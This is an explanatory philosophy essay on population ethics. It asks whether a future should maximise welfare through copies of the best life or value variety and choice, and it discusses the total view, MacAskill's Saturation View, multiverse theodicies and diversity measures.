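# Choice or Optimisation: What to Value in a Future with Many Kinds of Worlds

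## The question and the ideas needed to discuss it

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Much of it concerns quantity, such as whether a very large population with modest lives could be better than a small one with splendid lives. A more recent question is what kinds of lives there should be. Suppose the future could hold an enormous number of lives in many different societies and environments, and people now alive can influence what those lives are like. They might work out which life is best and aim for as many instances of it as possible, aim for a wide range of good lives, or leave the choice to the future inhabitants and try to ensure that they can change course.

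A *future* here means everything that happens from now on, taken as one outcome to compare with others. A *world* is one society or environment within a future, with its own way of life, so a single future may contain millions of worlds. Philosophers often use "world" to mean the whole outcome instead.

### Three futures

In *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft from the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill describes two futures. In the *varied future*, a vast number of individuals all lead very good lives, and they differ enormously in body, personality, interests, talents and accomplishments. Near-duplicates are rare, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. The *copied future* has the same number of individuals, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in the varied future, with the same character and life history. It is a *monoculture*,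 meaning a future that consists almost wholly of copies of one life or experience.

Welfare is how well a life or an experience goes for the one who has it. The copied future does better on every familiar measure of it, with a higher total, a higher average and perfect equality among its inhabitants. MacAskill still judges the varied future better. He thinks the comparison matters because digital minds, if they become possible, would allow exact copying on a huge scale. No society has yet faced a clear choice between variety and higher welfare, because past attempts to enforce uniformity tended to make people worse off.

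Freedom is not part of this comparison. A planner could have designed every life in the varied future and then closed off the alternatives, and the description would still fit. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, a critical reply, adds that the people with varied lives pursue their own aspirations and that an "intelligent designer" picks the life to copy. Someone who prefers the varied lives in this version may be reacting to the sameness of the copies, to the designer, or to both.

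A third case helps to distinguish these. In the *open future*, the same number of people live in many worlds that they start, change and abandon for themselves. They have several real options and the ability to judge them, and they can leave a world or revise the way of life they took up there. Nobody selected the overall result. It may be as diverse as the varied future, or most people may drift into a few popular ways of life. Some may choose badly and end up worse off than anyone in the other two futures.

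Suppose a planner designed the varied future and prevented its inhabitants from leaving, and the open future turns out to be exactly as diverse and happy. If only welfare and variety matter, the two futures are equally good. Preferring the open future therefore means giving weight to what its inhabitants could have done, whether or not they did it. Capacity for choice depends partly on options that nobody took, so two futures might contain much the same events and still differ in how much of it their inhabitants have.

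### Good in itself and good for its effects

We also need the distinction between intrinsic and instrumental value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces it by asking why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good for their needs to be satisfied, and that may be good because it pleases them. If we keep asking why, at some point we have to answer that something just is good. That thing has *intrinsic* value, meaning it is good for its own sake. Everything earlier in the chain of answers has extrinsic value, which it derives from something else. The most familiar extrinsic value is *instrumental*, the value of a means to an end.

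G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher who made intrinsic value central to twentieth-century ethics, proposed testing for it by imagining a thing existing in complete isolation and asking whether its existence would be good. Moore thought this test counted against the view that only pleasure is good, because on that view a world of pure pleasure is better than one with slightly less pleasure that also contains knowledge, love, beauty and moral qualities. His argument is different from the case against the copied future. Someone can agree with Moore entirely and still prefer the copies, since every copy of the best life may have plenty of knowledge, love and beauty in it.

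The same point applies to lists of intrinsic goods. William Frankena's list, which the encyclopedia entry reproduces as one of the most comprehensive, includes both freedom and "adventure and novelty". But a copied person can enjoy novelty if the copied life is adventurous. The copied future lacks difference *between* lives, which is a feature of the future as a whole and not of anyone in it. Capacity for choice differs from variety because individual people have it or lack it. It might therefore be part of their welfare, in which case a theory that counts only welfare already counts it, or it might be good in addition to their welfare.

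With this distinction in hand, four claims come apart that discussions of the future tend to run together.

One claim is that variety is good in itself. People who hold this view prefer the varied future to the copied one, even though no copy is worse off because the others exist. They would also think something had been lost if everyone in the open future freely chose the same life.

Another view is that choice is good in itself. People who hold this view don't object to that convergence, so long as people could have done otherwise and still can, but they do object to the planner's version of the varied future, however varied it is.

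One could also hold that variety and choice are good only for their effects. Different societies try different things and learn from one another, and people who can leave a bad arrangement often do. On this view, nothing is wrong with the copied future once we stipulate that every life in it is excellent and nothing is left to discover. In the Forethought draft, MacAskill considers this explanation and a related one, that people who are unsure what is valuable prefer diversity as a hedge. He grants that both have some force, but reports an intuition that the copied future is still worse after allowing for them. Readers whose own preference fades under the stipulation have some reason to think they valued variety and choice only for their effects.

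The remaining claim is that nobody is entitled to settle the matter for others. This is a claim about authority, and it leaves open which future is best. A person can believe that the copied future would be the best of the three and still deny that anyone may impose it, much as one may believe that a neighbour's marriage is a mistake without having any right to end it. The Cosmos Institute essay makes a similar-sounding objection, that no theorist can derive the best future. Its main argument is that people learn what makes lives worth living by living, and most of the people concerned do not exist yet. If a theorist somehow acquired that knowledge, the objection would no longer hold, but the claim about entitlement still would. The essay comes closer to that claim when it holds that answers gain their standing by surviving deliberation. It also accepts that some futures are much better than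 others, so it does not object to comparing futures as such.

### What gets counted

Any measure of a future's welfare needs a unit. MacAskill calls this unit a *value-bearer*, meaning anything that can have a level of welfare. It may be a whole life, a single experience, or some other welfare event such as the satisfaction of one preference. The choice of unit affects what counts as a monoculture. Suppose the life in the copied future includes a childhood by the sea, a scientific career and several love affairs. This future contains only one kind of value-bearer if the unit is a life, but thousands of kinds, each repeated once per copy, if the unit is an experience. Counted by experiences, it would still be far less diverse than the varied future, but the difference is smaller than it first seems.

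What raises welfare is a separate question. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and the absence of pain raise it. Others hold that getting what one wants raises it, or that several things on a list, such as friendship and knowledge, make a life go better. The descriptions of the three futures do not assume any particular answer.

### Promoting and honouring

Two people can agree that something is valuable and disagree about how to respond to it. Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, has given the standard account of this disagreement. *Promoting* a value means bringing about as much of it as possible, wherever it occurs. *Honouring* it means respecting it in one's own conduct, even if that leads to less of it overall.

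Suppose Nadia has promised to return a neighbour's van by noon. On the way she meets five strangers stranded by a cancelled bus, who have each promised to be somewhere by noon. If she drives them, they keep their promises but she breaks hers. All six promises are equally serious, and nothing else is at stake. Two people who both value promise-keeping could act differently in her place. Someone who promotes it would drive the strangers, because five kept promises are more than one, whereas someone who honours it would return the van.

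Pettit (2000), in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, makes the same point with two kinds of pacifist. One holds that each person must be non-violent even if more violence follows, while the other wants as little violence as possible and will, if necessary, fight a war to end all wars. The two often agree in practice, as when the Quakers and Bertrand Russell both opposed the First World War. They disagreed about the Second.

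The distinction also applies to the open future. Suppose an authority can keep ten worlds free only by sealing the borders of an eleventh. It should seal them if capacity for choice is a value to promote, but not if it is a value to honour, even though the ten worlds would then lose their freedom.

Philosophers disagree about how deep this contrast goes. Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, defines a constraint as a prohibition on doing an act of some kind even to prevent several others from doing comparable acts. Nadia's refusal to break her promise fits this definition. He argues that consequentialism, which assesses acts by their outcomes, accommodates constraints best, provided it allows outcomes to have different values for different agents. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, agrees that honouring amounts to promoting something relative to the agent,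 such as one's own respectful dealings, but he does not count it as consequentialist because it is agent-relative. Much of this dispute is about what to call consequentialist. In the sense that matters for the future, optimisation means ranking futures by a measure of value that is the same for everyone and aiming for the highest score the resources allow. Nadia does not optimise in that sense when she returns the van, whether or not we call her ethics consequentialist.

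### From "good" to "maximise"

"X is good" does not imply "we should produce as much X as we can". Pettit's definition of consequentialism has two parts. The first is that certain values rank possible states of affairs, and the second is that the right choice is one that promotes those values overall. "X is good" gives us at most part of the ranking, and it does not establish how we should respond to X.

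The gap leaves room for several reasonable positions. If exits from a world are good because they let people escape bad rulers, then the hundredth exit adds almost nothing. The value of a good may also depend on what accompanies it. Ruth Chang argues, in work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) discusses, that extra pleasure may fail to improve a life if it throws the rest out of balance. Elizabeth Anderson, whom the same entry covers, thinks that maximising is the wrong model for some goods. Loving parents, for example, do not love an "aggregate child collective" in which one child might be sacrificed for another.

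Someone might say instead that a satisfactory amount of X is enough. Pettit replies that settling for this is irrational whenever getting the most would be just as easy. That seems right against someone who admits that more would be better, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks that more X has no further value past a certain level.

An optimiser doesn't have to calculate constantly. Consequentialists have long distinguished the standard that makes a choice right from the method people should use to choose, and they recommend whichever method does best by that standard. Someone can therefore favour the open future without rejecting optimisation, because they believe free people discover better lives than planners do.

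There remains the question of what to maximise. Critics of optimisation often have in mind a single good, such as pleasure, that swallows everything else. But an optimiser can maximise a weighted mix. Let W be the welfare in a future, D its variety and C its capacity for choice, and let its value be

V = W + aD + bC,

where a and b fix how much variety and choice count against welfare. Give the copied future a welfare score of 100 and a variety score of 0, and the varied future 95 and 50 (the numbers are invented), and leave C equal. The varied future then scores higher whenever a is greater than 0.1. A person who reasons this way rejects the copied future and is still an optimiser.

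However, an optimiser who values several goods may still produce only one of them, depending on how they value them. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and each yields 3 points of value if spent on pleasure and 2 if spent on knowledge. The highest score comes from spending everything on pleasure. A split is best only if returns diminish or the goods enhance each other. For example, if the value of each good equals the square root of the resources spent on it, an even split scores about 14, while putting everything into one good scores 10.

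Pluralism about values does not by itself refute optimisation. Pluralists hold that there are several basic values which do not reduce to one another, while monists hold that there is only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pluralism points out that even utilitarians can be pluralists, if they hold that welfare has several irreducible parts. *Consequentialism* (2020), an encyclopedia article, goes beyond welfare and lists fellowship, creativity, art and ecosystems among the things a pluralist may count as good in themselves and still seek to promote. A monist can also reject optimisation. Pettit gives the example of a Quaker-like pacifist who is assumed to recognise only one value and refuses to maximise it.

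Pluralism makes comparison a problem for an optimiser. In Chang's terms, two goods are *incommensurable* if no common unit measures them both precisely. They are *incomparable* if no comparison holds between them at all, so that neither is better and they are not equally good. Incommensurable goods can still be comparable. We have no unit for weighing music against mathematics, yet a great symphony is plainly a larger achievement than a routine sum. Pettit, who defends maximising, accepts that some options are good in such different ways that no single scale ranks them. An optimiser who faces two such futures can still reject any future that is worse than both, but the ranking doesn't determine which of the two to choose.

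### Four positions

On the *total view*, one future is better than another exactly when its total welfare is greater. Its supporters would find the kind of life that produces the most welfare from the available resources and create as many such lives as possible. Others, including MacAskill in his Saturation View, count *variety as part of the good*. They also aim at the best future, but they think a wide range of good lives or experiences helps to make it the best. A third group puts *the inhabitants' choice* first, in the spirit of Robert Nozick's framework of communities that people may found, join and leave. They want people to shape their own worlds and think no one should select the result for them. A fourth group wants to *keep options open* by avoiding lock-in, a state of affairs that later people cannot change. They would rather divide the future among rival ideals than risk all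 of it on one.

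## Producing the best kind of life as often as possible

The case for the total view begins with impartiality. A given amount of welfare is worth the same whoever has it and wherever they live. A happy year for someone in Lisbon is as good as an equally happy year for someone in another galaxy, and the two together are twice as good as either alone. Anyone who accepts this has accepted most of what is needed to rank futures by their total welfare.

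When resources are scarce, creating a variety of lives can mean less total welfare. Suppose a civilisation has 1,000 units of resources to spend on creating lives. A life of kind A requires 10 units and has a welfare of 10, while a life of kind B has the same welfare but requires 12.5 units. The civilisation can create 100 people with A-lives or 80 with B-lives, so if it chooses B, or a mixture, fewer excellent lives will exist than could have. If B-lives instead require 10 units but have a welfare of 9, everyone with a B-life is worse off than the person who could have existed in their place. In both cases, supporters of the total view doubt that the variety is worth the lost welfare.

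Some philosophers deny that the missing twenty people are a loss. On the person-affecting view, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone who exists in both (Li and Saad 2023, *The Multiverse Theodicy Meets Population Ethics*). This view is hard to apply to whole futures, because which future we choose affects who exists. If a civilisation creates a hundred people with a welfare of 3 each when it could have created a hundred different people with a welfare of 10 each, nobody exists in both outcomes, and the view implies that the second would have been no better.

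The total view gives no weight to sameness itself, so if two kinds of life produced exactly the same welfare per unit of resources, any mixture of them would be equally good. MacAskill allows for such ties in the Forethought draft, where he writes that, given fixed resources, no population is better than one that consists only of replicas of a small number of beings. A monoculture is strictly better when one kind of life produces even slightly more welfare per unit of resources than the rest.

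The kind of life that produces the most welfare per unit of resources need not be the best kind. Suppose a splendid life has a welfare of 100 and uses 50 units of resources, while a modest life has a welfare of 3 and uses 1 unit. With 1,000 units, the civilisation can create 20 splendid lives, with a total welfare of 2,000, or 1,000 modest ones, with a total of 3,000. On the total view, creating the modest lives is better. Derek Parfit used the name *Repugnant Conclusion* for the general claim that, for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. MacAskill thinks the arguments for the total view are fairly strong, but he lists monoculture and a more extreme version of the Repugnant Conclusion among the view's least intuitive implications.

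### From three lives to three copies

MacAskill derives a monoculture without adding up welfare, using two principles that almost all prominent theories of population ethics accept.

*Pareto* is the principle that one future is better than another if both contain the same value-bearers, each of them is at least as well off in the first as in the second, and at least one is better off in the first.

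*Anonymity*: if two futures contain the same number of value-bearers at each level of welfare, then they are equally good.

In a varied future with three inhabitants, Ana builds boats and has a welfare of 8, Bram teaches and has 9, and Chidi composes music and has 10. In a *raised future*, Ana still builds boats and Bram still teaches, but both have a welfare of 10, and Chidi's life is unchanged. Two people are better off and nobody is worse off, so by Pareto the raised future is better than the varied one. In a copied future, three people all live Chidi's life. The raised and copied futures both have three people at 10, so by Anonymity they are equally good. The copied future is therefore better than the varied one. The same steps work for any number of lives.

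| Future | Welfare levels | Kinds of life | Total | Average | Total above a critical level of 5 | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 8, 9, 10 | 3 | 27 | 9 | 12 | 2 |
| Raised | 10, 10, 10 | 3 | 30 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Copied | 10, 10, 10 | 1 | 30 | 10 | 15 | 0 |

The argument only requires comparing the raised future with the other two. It doesn't matter if nobody could produce the raised future, perhaps because no boatbuilder's life can reach 10 on the available budget.

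People who value variety can accept the first step, since the three lives remain different, but they have to reject the second. Anonymity is partly a statement of impartiality. If Ana and Chidi exchanged welfare levels, few of us would think the future had become better or worse. But anonymity also requires us to ignore what kinds of life people lead. Replacing Ana's boatbuilding with a second run of Chidi's career doesn't exchange welfare between two people, and a person could be impartial between Ana and Chidi and still care about the replacement.

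Someone who prefers the varied future has to restrict Pareto as well as Anonymity. Suppose Ana and Bram could have lived Chidi's life, event for event. The same three people would then exist in both the varied and the copied futures, and two of them would be better off in the copied one, so Pareto alone would rank that future higher. The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes this kind of argument when he complains that variety benefits no one.

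The table shows why theories that differ in many other ways give the same ranking here. The average view ranks the copied future higher because its average welfare is higher. Egalitarians who also care about welfare can favour it too, since the copies are all equally well off. A *critical-level view* subtracts a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding, so that only lives above that level improve the future. Both futures have the same number of people, so the subtraction cancels out. All these theories rank futures using only the list of welfare levels, an approach MacAskill calls *formal welfarism*, and the raised and copied futures have the same list. He notes that a theory of this kind could at most treat the varied and copied futures as incomparable. It could not count variety as a reason to rank the varied one higher.

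The theories disagree about which life to copy and how often. On the average view, one person with Chidi's life is as good as a billion, so there is no reason to produce the life as often as possible. On a critical-level view, the number of lives does matter, but the life to copy may be different. If the critical level is 2, each splendid life in the earlier example contributes 98 for 50 units, or nearly 2 per unit, while each modest life contributes 1 for 1 unit, so the civilisation should copy the splendid life. The result is a monoculture in both cases, though a far more appealing one than the total view leads to with the same numbers.

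The derivation becomes a practical recommendation only if digital minds are possible and can have welfare. MacAskill describes a civilisation that searches for mind designs that turn resources into welfare unusually well, then runs as many perfect copies of the best one as it can. An optimiser has reason to keep experimenting as long as further searching is likely to gain more welfare than it loses. Once the search is over, a new design would use resources that could have gone to another copy of the best one. Critics call this "tiling the universe with hedonium", after an imaginary substance that yields as much pleasure as matter can.

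### Ignoring the people a choice does not affect

Another argument that leads to the copied future uses *separability*, the principle that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. Let P and P′ be two groups that we could create, and let Q be a group that exists whatever we do. A theory is separable if it ranks P above P′ exactly when it ranks P and Q together above P′ and Q together.

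The average view fails this test. Suppose we can create either one person with a welfare of 10 or two people with a welfare of 9 each. If nobody else has ever lived, the average view favours creating the one person. Now add ten ancient Egyptians, each with a welfare of 5. Creating one person gives an average of about 5.45, and creating two gives about 5.67, so the average view now favours creating two. It seems absurd to have to study how happy the Egyptians were before deciding whom to create. Under the total view, we can ignore the Egyptians because they add the same 50 points to both totals.

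Separability also seems to fit the idea that each being's welfare matters in its own right. In replies to comments on the Forethought draft, MacAskill describes one path from that idea to the total view. He calls this path "disuniting", a term from the philosopher John Broome. If the boundaries between persons have no deep moral importance, we can treat each moment of experience as contributing independently of what happens at other moments or in other lives, and it is then natural to add the contributions together.

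Separability lets us reach the copied future by replacing one person at a time. We start again with Ana at 8, Bram at 9 and Chidi at 10, and grant that a single life like Chidi's is better than a single life like Ana's or Bram's. We first replace Ana with a copy of Chidi. Bram and the original Chidi exist either way, so we should ignore them, and the replacement is an improvement. We then replace Bram with another copy, ignoring the two Chidis, and the future improves again. We now have three Chidis, and the argument has used neither Pareto nor Anonymity. To resist it, one has to reject separability by saying that the second or third Chidi is worth less because the others exist.

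MacAskill accepts that anyone who values variety must do so. Whether it is better to create Bram or another Chidi will then depend on how many people like Chidi there are elsewhere, perhaps on planets that no one here will ever observe. Li and Saad find it implausible that what we should do depends on things with no causal connection to us.

How much this should count against variety depends on what else a person believes. MacAskill reports a theorem by Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson that, given some standard technical assumptions, only critical-level views are separable. The total view is the critical-level view whose level is zero, and it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. If the level is higher, adding a life that is worth living but falls below it makes the future worse. A person who finds both results unacceptable already has a reason to give up separability, whatever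 they think of copies, so the objection counts less for them. It counts heavily against variety for someone who can accept the Repugnant Conclusion, because they don't have that reason.

### What a perfect creator would make

Philosophers of religion have had a similar debate about what a perfectly good and all-powerful God would create, partly to explain how such a God could be responsible for a universe with as much evil as ours. They use "universe" to mean a self-contained region of space and time, which is roughly equivalent to a world here. Reality may contain many universes.

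Donald Turner argues that God would create every universe with more good in it than evil. In *Theism, Possible Worlds, and the Multiverse*, Kraay (2010) argues similarly that God creates all and only the universes worth creating. He reasons that a creator who left out a worthwhile universe could be surpassed, which is impossible for a perfect being. Our own universe could then be far from the best and still be among those God creates. This looks like an argument for enormous variety from the premise that more good is better.

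Monton (2010), in *Against Multiverse Theodicies*, replies that God could also create duplicates. He imagines a universe U in which a creature suffers pointlessly, and a universe Nice-U that is exactly like U except that the creature is spared. If God has already made Nice-U, Monton sees no reason to add U when God could add another Nice-U instead. His argument favours repeating a better universe over making a new and worse one, though he doesn't claim that God would copy only the best universe. He also doubts that any collection is the best possible, since God could always add more duplicates.

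Turner and Kraay could avoid this if exact copies were impossible, and Kraay denies that a multiverse can contain them. He relies on the identity of indiscernibles, the principle that two things can't share all their properties. Monton thinks the principle is false, because God could surely make two universes that differ only in the distance between two particles, and it would be odd if God couldn't also make them with the distances equal. Monton's argument would also work with near-copies. Timothy O'Connor offers another defence, asking why a master artisan would pursue "mere duplication". Perhaps goodness depends on which types of good exist and not on how many instances there are. Monton answers by imagining a philosopher who tells a community that nobody else need bother with a happy marriage, because John and Jane already have one. Sam and Sarah would rightly ignore this advice, and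 Monton thinks they should do so even if their marriage would be happy in exactly the same way. The example is effective against the claim that repeated goods add nothing, but not against the weaker claim that they add less.

According to *God and the Multiverse* (Kraay, 2015), Turner himself replied differently, holding that God would create every good universe and, if duplicates are possible, all the duplicates as well. Kraay raises a similar objection to Monton in *The Theistic Multiverse* (2012), arguing that if each worthwhile universe adds to the goodness of reality, God has sufficient reason to create each one, including ours.

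This seems right for a creator with unlimited resources, who never has to make Nice-U *instead of* U, but we do have to choose. MacAskill draws the same contrast in discussing "Answer to Job", a story by Scott Alexander in which God explains why he made Job. God's alternative to creating Job was creating nothing, whereas our alternative to a good and novel life may be a better life of a familiar kind. The principle that leads a perfect creator to make every kind of good universe therefore implies that a civilisation with limited resources should make only one kind. So Turner's and Kraay's view doesn't support variety when resources are scarce. In that case, an optimiser would recommend making another Nice-U, as Monton prefers.

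Li and Saad argue that the principle fails even without scarcity. Suppose adding a worthwhile universe always makes reality better. If we start with one superb universe of value 100, then adding one like ours, of value 10, is an improvement (the numbers are invented). Two universes of value 56 would be better still, since they are equal and their total is 112 instead of 110. If we then add another universe of value 10, the total is 122, and three universes of value 41 would be better because they are equal and total 123. If we repeat this often enough, with a small gain each time, a huge collection of universes barely better than ours turns out to be better than the superb one. Parfit's *Mere Addition Paradox* applies the same reasoning to lives to reach the Repugnant Conclusion. Li and Saad infer that adding a worthwhile universe sometimes makes reality worse, and that God would not create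 every worthwhile universe.

### Copying communities

The arguments for copying Chidi depend on the doubtful assumption that his welfare stays at 10 when everybody else is Chidi too. Chidi's life presumably includes parents, rivals, an audience and a few people he fell in love with. If everyone in the future is a copy of him, either those people are missing or he only imagines them.

A reader who commented on MacAskill's replies uses this to avoid the original conclusion. Suppose relationships are part of what makes a life go well, and a friendship with one's own duplicate is worth less than one with somebody different. If a planner filled the future with copies of the best-off person, the copies would be worse off than the original, so the planner would have to copy a whole community instead. This reply doesn't reject separability, which concerns how much a person's welfare counts, because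 it is only about how much welfare a person has in given surroundings.

It also doesn't affect the derivation. Suppose there are three different towns of a thousand people each, all with rich relationships. Everyone has a welfare of 8 in the first town, 9 in the second and 10 in the third. By Pareto, raising everyone in the first two towns to 10 would be better. Three copies of the third town would also have three thousand people at 10, so by Anonymity they would be just as good as the improved towns. They would therefore be better than the original three towns, so the argument again favours a monoculture, this time of identical towns.

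How much variety survives depends on what relationships contribute to a good life. A hedonist may say that a convincing experience of friendship is as good as friendship, in which case a planner could go back to copying single minds and give them illusory friends. If real friends matter, copying a town might be enough. If a good life also draws on distant strangers, foreign traditions and a long history of argument, the planner could need to copy something like the whole Earth. The commenter doubts that repeating an improved Earth would be obviously worse than a more pluralistic future, since each Earth would contain billions of different people.

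That answers the objection that the copied future's inhabitants had only themselves for company, but not the objection that so many good kinds of life never exist, because every additional Earth has only the same kinds of life as the first.

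## Counting variety as part of the good

A long tradition in Western philosophy treats the absence of good kinds of life as a defect in the whole. In Plato's *Timaeus*, the maker of the universe is good and without envy, and so includes every kind of living thing. Some six centuries later, Plotinus ranked all beings on a scale from the most perfect to the least. Arthur Lovejoy traced this tradition in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936) and called the idea that no genuine possibility stays unrealised forever the *principle of plenitude*. Kuyper Foundation's *The Great Chain of Verbiage* (2019) quotes his judgement that Plato and Aristotle supplied the ingredients of the scheme and the Neoplatonists first organised them. Aristotle rejected plenitude because he thought something can be possible and never exist.

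Leibniz, who held that God chose the best of all possible universes, believed that wisdom demands variety. In the *Theodicy* (1710) he doubts that anyone would call it reasonable to own a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil. Aquinas had made a similar point when he wrote that an angel is better than a stone, but it doesn't follow that two angels are better than an angel and a stone. *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Baum and Owe, 2024) quotes this passage.

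Aquinas's remark comes closest to the problem of the copied future, because it involves only two places to fill. Plenitude in Lovejoy's sense would require everything possible to exist, which a civilisation with limited resources can't achieve. Such a civilisation has to know how much welfare a given amount of variety is worth. Some recent philosophers try to answer this by keeping optimisation but changing what is optimised.

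### Copied Colonies

In *Valuing Diversity*, Livermore (2024) imagines a society that sends huge vessels to other stars, each to become the permanent home of about a million people. The vessels carry frozen embryos, and robots raise the first generation. Under the Identical Plan, the society splits one set of a million embryos into identical twins and sends the same population everywhere. This is so much easier that the society can found many more colonies. Under the Unique Plan, there are fewer colonies, but each has a different population. Every life is worth living under either plan.

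Livermore sets aside two practical reasons to prefer the Unique Plan. Having different populations insures against unforeseen dangers, so he stipulates that the Identical Plan's extra colonies more than make up for the added risk. People might also find their own projects less worthwhile if thousands of near-copies were pursuing the same ones, so he stipulates that these colonists don't mind. Total welfare is then higher under the Identical Plan, so anyone who still prefers the Unique Plan seems to value variety for its own sake.

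As with the copied towns, nobody here lives among duplicates of themselves. The repetition is between communities that never meet.

Livermore calls his theory *heteric welfarism*, from the Greek for "different". It counts the diversity of experiences alongside the amount of welfare and its fair distribution. Like equality, diversity is a pattern across lives, and egalitarians already accept that such patterns can matter. But Livermore gives no weight to anything outside experience. He sees no moral difference between a beautiful planet and an ugly one if nobody ever sees either, whereas G. E. Moore thought the beautiful one better.

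The theory implies that the extinction of the Neanderthals was a grave loss, because they probably experienced the world differently from us. It also gives us reason to preserve endangered languages and cultures, and to create new kinds of minds. Livermore sees a drawback in feeding predators a vegetarian diet to spare their prey, because half-tame animals might have a narrower range of experiences.

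### Measuring difference

Counting kinds is a crude measure of diversity, because two species of ant would count for as much as an ant and a primate. Livermore prefers the economist Martin Weitzman's measure, which uses the distances between things. We start with any member of a set and repeatedly add the remaining member nearest to any already picked, noting that distance each time, until none is left. The diversity of the set is the sum of these distances.

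Suppose that lives of kinds A and B are 1 apart, and that each is 5 away from C. If we start with A, we add B at a distance of 1 and then C at a distance of 5, for a total diversity of 6. Starting with C adds 5 and then 1, which gives the same total. Losing A would reduce diversity from 6 to 5, while losing C would reduce it to 1. A civilisation that could save only A or C would have more reason to save C, even if the two kinds of life were equally good. A copy of A is at a distance of 0 from the original, so a future containing only copies of A has no diversity, however many people live in it.

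Weitzman's measure ignores how many lives there are of each kind. By this measure, a billion A-lives with a single B and a single C are as diverse as three equal groups. If a planner added Weitzman diversity to total welfare, the best plan might be a near-monoculture with one specimen of every other kind, which is not what people who dislike the copied future have in mind. Baum and Owe begin from Andy Stirling's broader definition, which includes the balance between kinds as well as the number of kinds and how much they differ, so lone specimens add less.

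Measuring the distances is harder. Biologists can compare two species by how long ago they last shared an ancestor, but experiences have no family tree. Livermore thinks rough comparisons are still possible. A horse's experience is closer to a cat's than to an octopus's, and two American undergraduates have more in common with each other than either has with a Sumerian farmer of 2500 BC.

How much variety a world has also depends on whether we count experiences or lives. Suppose that in one case Abe has the experiences X, Y and Z, Betty has X, Y and Y, and Caleb has X, Z and Z, while in another case all three people have X, Y and Z. Each experience occurs three times in both cases, so the experiences are equally diverse, but the first case has three kinds of life and the second has only one. Livermore leans towards counting lives, because he doubts that anyone can separate a single experience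 from the stream it belongs to.

### The Saturation View

MacAskill is developing the Saturation View with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. They change how welfare adds up instead of giving diversity its own term.

We can imagine a map of every possible *type* of value-bearer. If the value-bearers are experiences, a type is a combination of qualities, such as what the experience is about, how complex it is, and whether it feels more like awe or cosiness. An experience's type does not include how good it is. The more two types differ, the greater the *distance* between them on the map.

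Each value-bearer with positive welfare adds *intensity* in proportion to that welfare, most at its own point and less at nearby points. A *saturation function*, φ, then converts the total intensity at each point into a number between 0 and 1. The function is concave, rising quickly at first and then flattening as it approaches 1, which it never reaches. The Forethought draft compares the map to a colour wheel lit by many small lamps, where the first lamps on a dark patch brighten it noticeably and each further lamp makes less difference.

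The value of a future is

V = ∫ K(t) φ(I⁺(t)) dt − ∫ K(t) φ(I⁻(t)) dt.

I⁺(t) is the intensity at point t from good experiences and I⁻(t) is the intensity from bad ones. K(t) is the most value available at that point, and the integrals add up the results over the whole map. (MacAskill is unsure whether varied suffering is worse than uniform suffering, and so whether the second term should mirror the first.)

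The view keeps parts of the principles that led to the copied future. If Ana the boatbuilder and Bram the teacher become happier while their lives stay the same type, the future improves. MacAskill calls this *Fixed-Type Pareto*. He also accepts a version of Anonymity that applies when two futures contain the same types at the same welfare levels. Neither principle permits replacing Ana and Bram with two more Chidis.

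MacAskill wants φ to stay almost straight until near-copies are extremely numerous, so two exact copies of a good life would be worth nearly twice as much as one. One function he suggests is φ(x) = x/(1 + xᵏ)^(1/k). With k = 10, it differs from a straight line by only about one part in 10,000 even halfway to the ceiling. The view would then agree closely with the total view for populations of ordinary size.

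### A map with nine cells

MacAskill illustrates the view with a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells are types with high welfare, good or bad, and the central cell is the type for welfare close to zero. A high-welfare value-bearer's welfare is spread equally over its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. That makes six cells for a type in the middle of a side and four for a type in a corner. The saturation function is φ(x) = x/(x + 1), and the value of a future without suffering is the sum of φ over the nine cells.

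Suppose a civilisation can produce 54 units of welfare. If it puts them all into one edge type, six cells each have an intensity of 9. Since φ(9) = 0.9, the future is worth 5.4. If it divides them evenly among the eight outer types, every cell has a positive intensity, about 3.9 in each corner, 6.75 on each edge and 11.25 in the centre. The future is then worth about 7.6.

| How the welfare is divided | Total welfare | Value |
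|---|---|---|
| All in one edge type | 27 | 4.9 |
| All in one edge type | 54 | 5.4 |
| All in one edge type | 108 | 5.7 |
| Evenly among eight types | 27 | 6.6 |
| Evenly among eight types | 54 | 7.6 |

Copies of a single edge type light only six cells, and each cell contributes less than 1, so the copies are always worth less than 6. An even spread of only 27 units is worth more than 6. A diverse population can therefore be better than any number of copies, whatever their total welfare.

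The ceiling also changes how the view handles risk. On the total view, if we rank gambles by expected value, a tiny chance of a sufficiently huge population is better than a guaranteed excellent future. But in the toy model every future is worth less than 9, so a guaranteed 7.6 beats any gamble that has less than an 84 per cent chance of success and yields nothing if it fails, however large the prize.

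### Blocking the Repugnant Conclusion

In the nine-cell model, a value-bearer with welfare below 0.01 belongs to the central type and contributes only to the central cell. A million of them at a welfare of 0.005 have a total welfare of 5,000 but are worth only 5,000/5,001, and adding more would never raise their value above 1. The even spread of 54 units is worth 7.6 with about a ninetieth of the total welfare. Some populations of excellent lives are therefore better than any number of barely good ones, so the Repugnant Conclusion is false in this model.

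The general assumption behind this is *low-welfare confinement*, which holds that the best possible future made up only of barely good value-bearers, however many and however diverse, is worth strictly less than the best future made up of better ones. This assumption also blocks the Mere Addition Paradox, in which we keep adding people with worse lives and then even out everyone's welfare. On the Saturation View, evening out is an improvement if the types stay the same. But if some types exist only at higher welfare, evening out can't bring the whole population down to a barely positive level without losing those types.

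Diminishing returns explain why an optimiser would prefer variety, but avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion also depends on the ceiling on value and on confinement. A commenter on the Forethought newsletter asks why value shouldn't grow like a logarithm, which flattens but has no upper limit. An optimiser would then still prefer variety, but enough barely good lives would again outweigh everything else.

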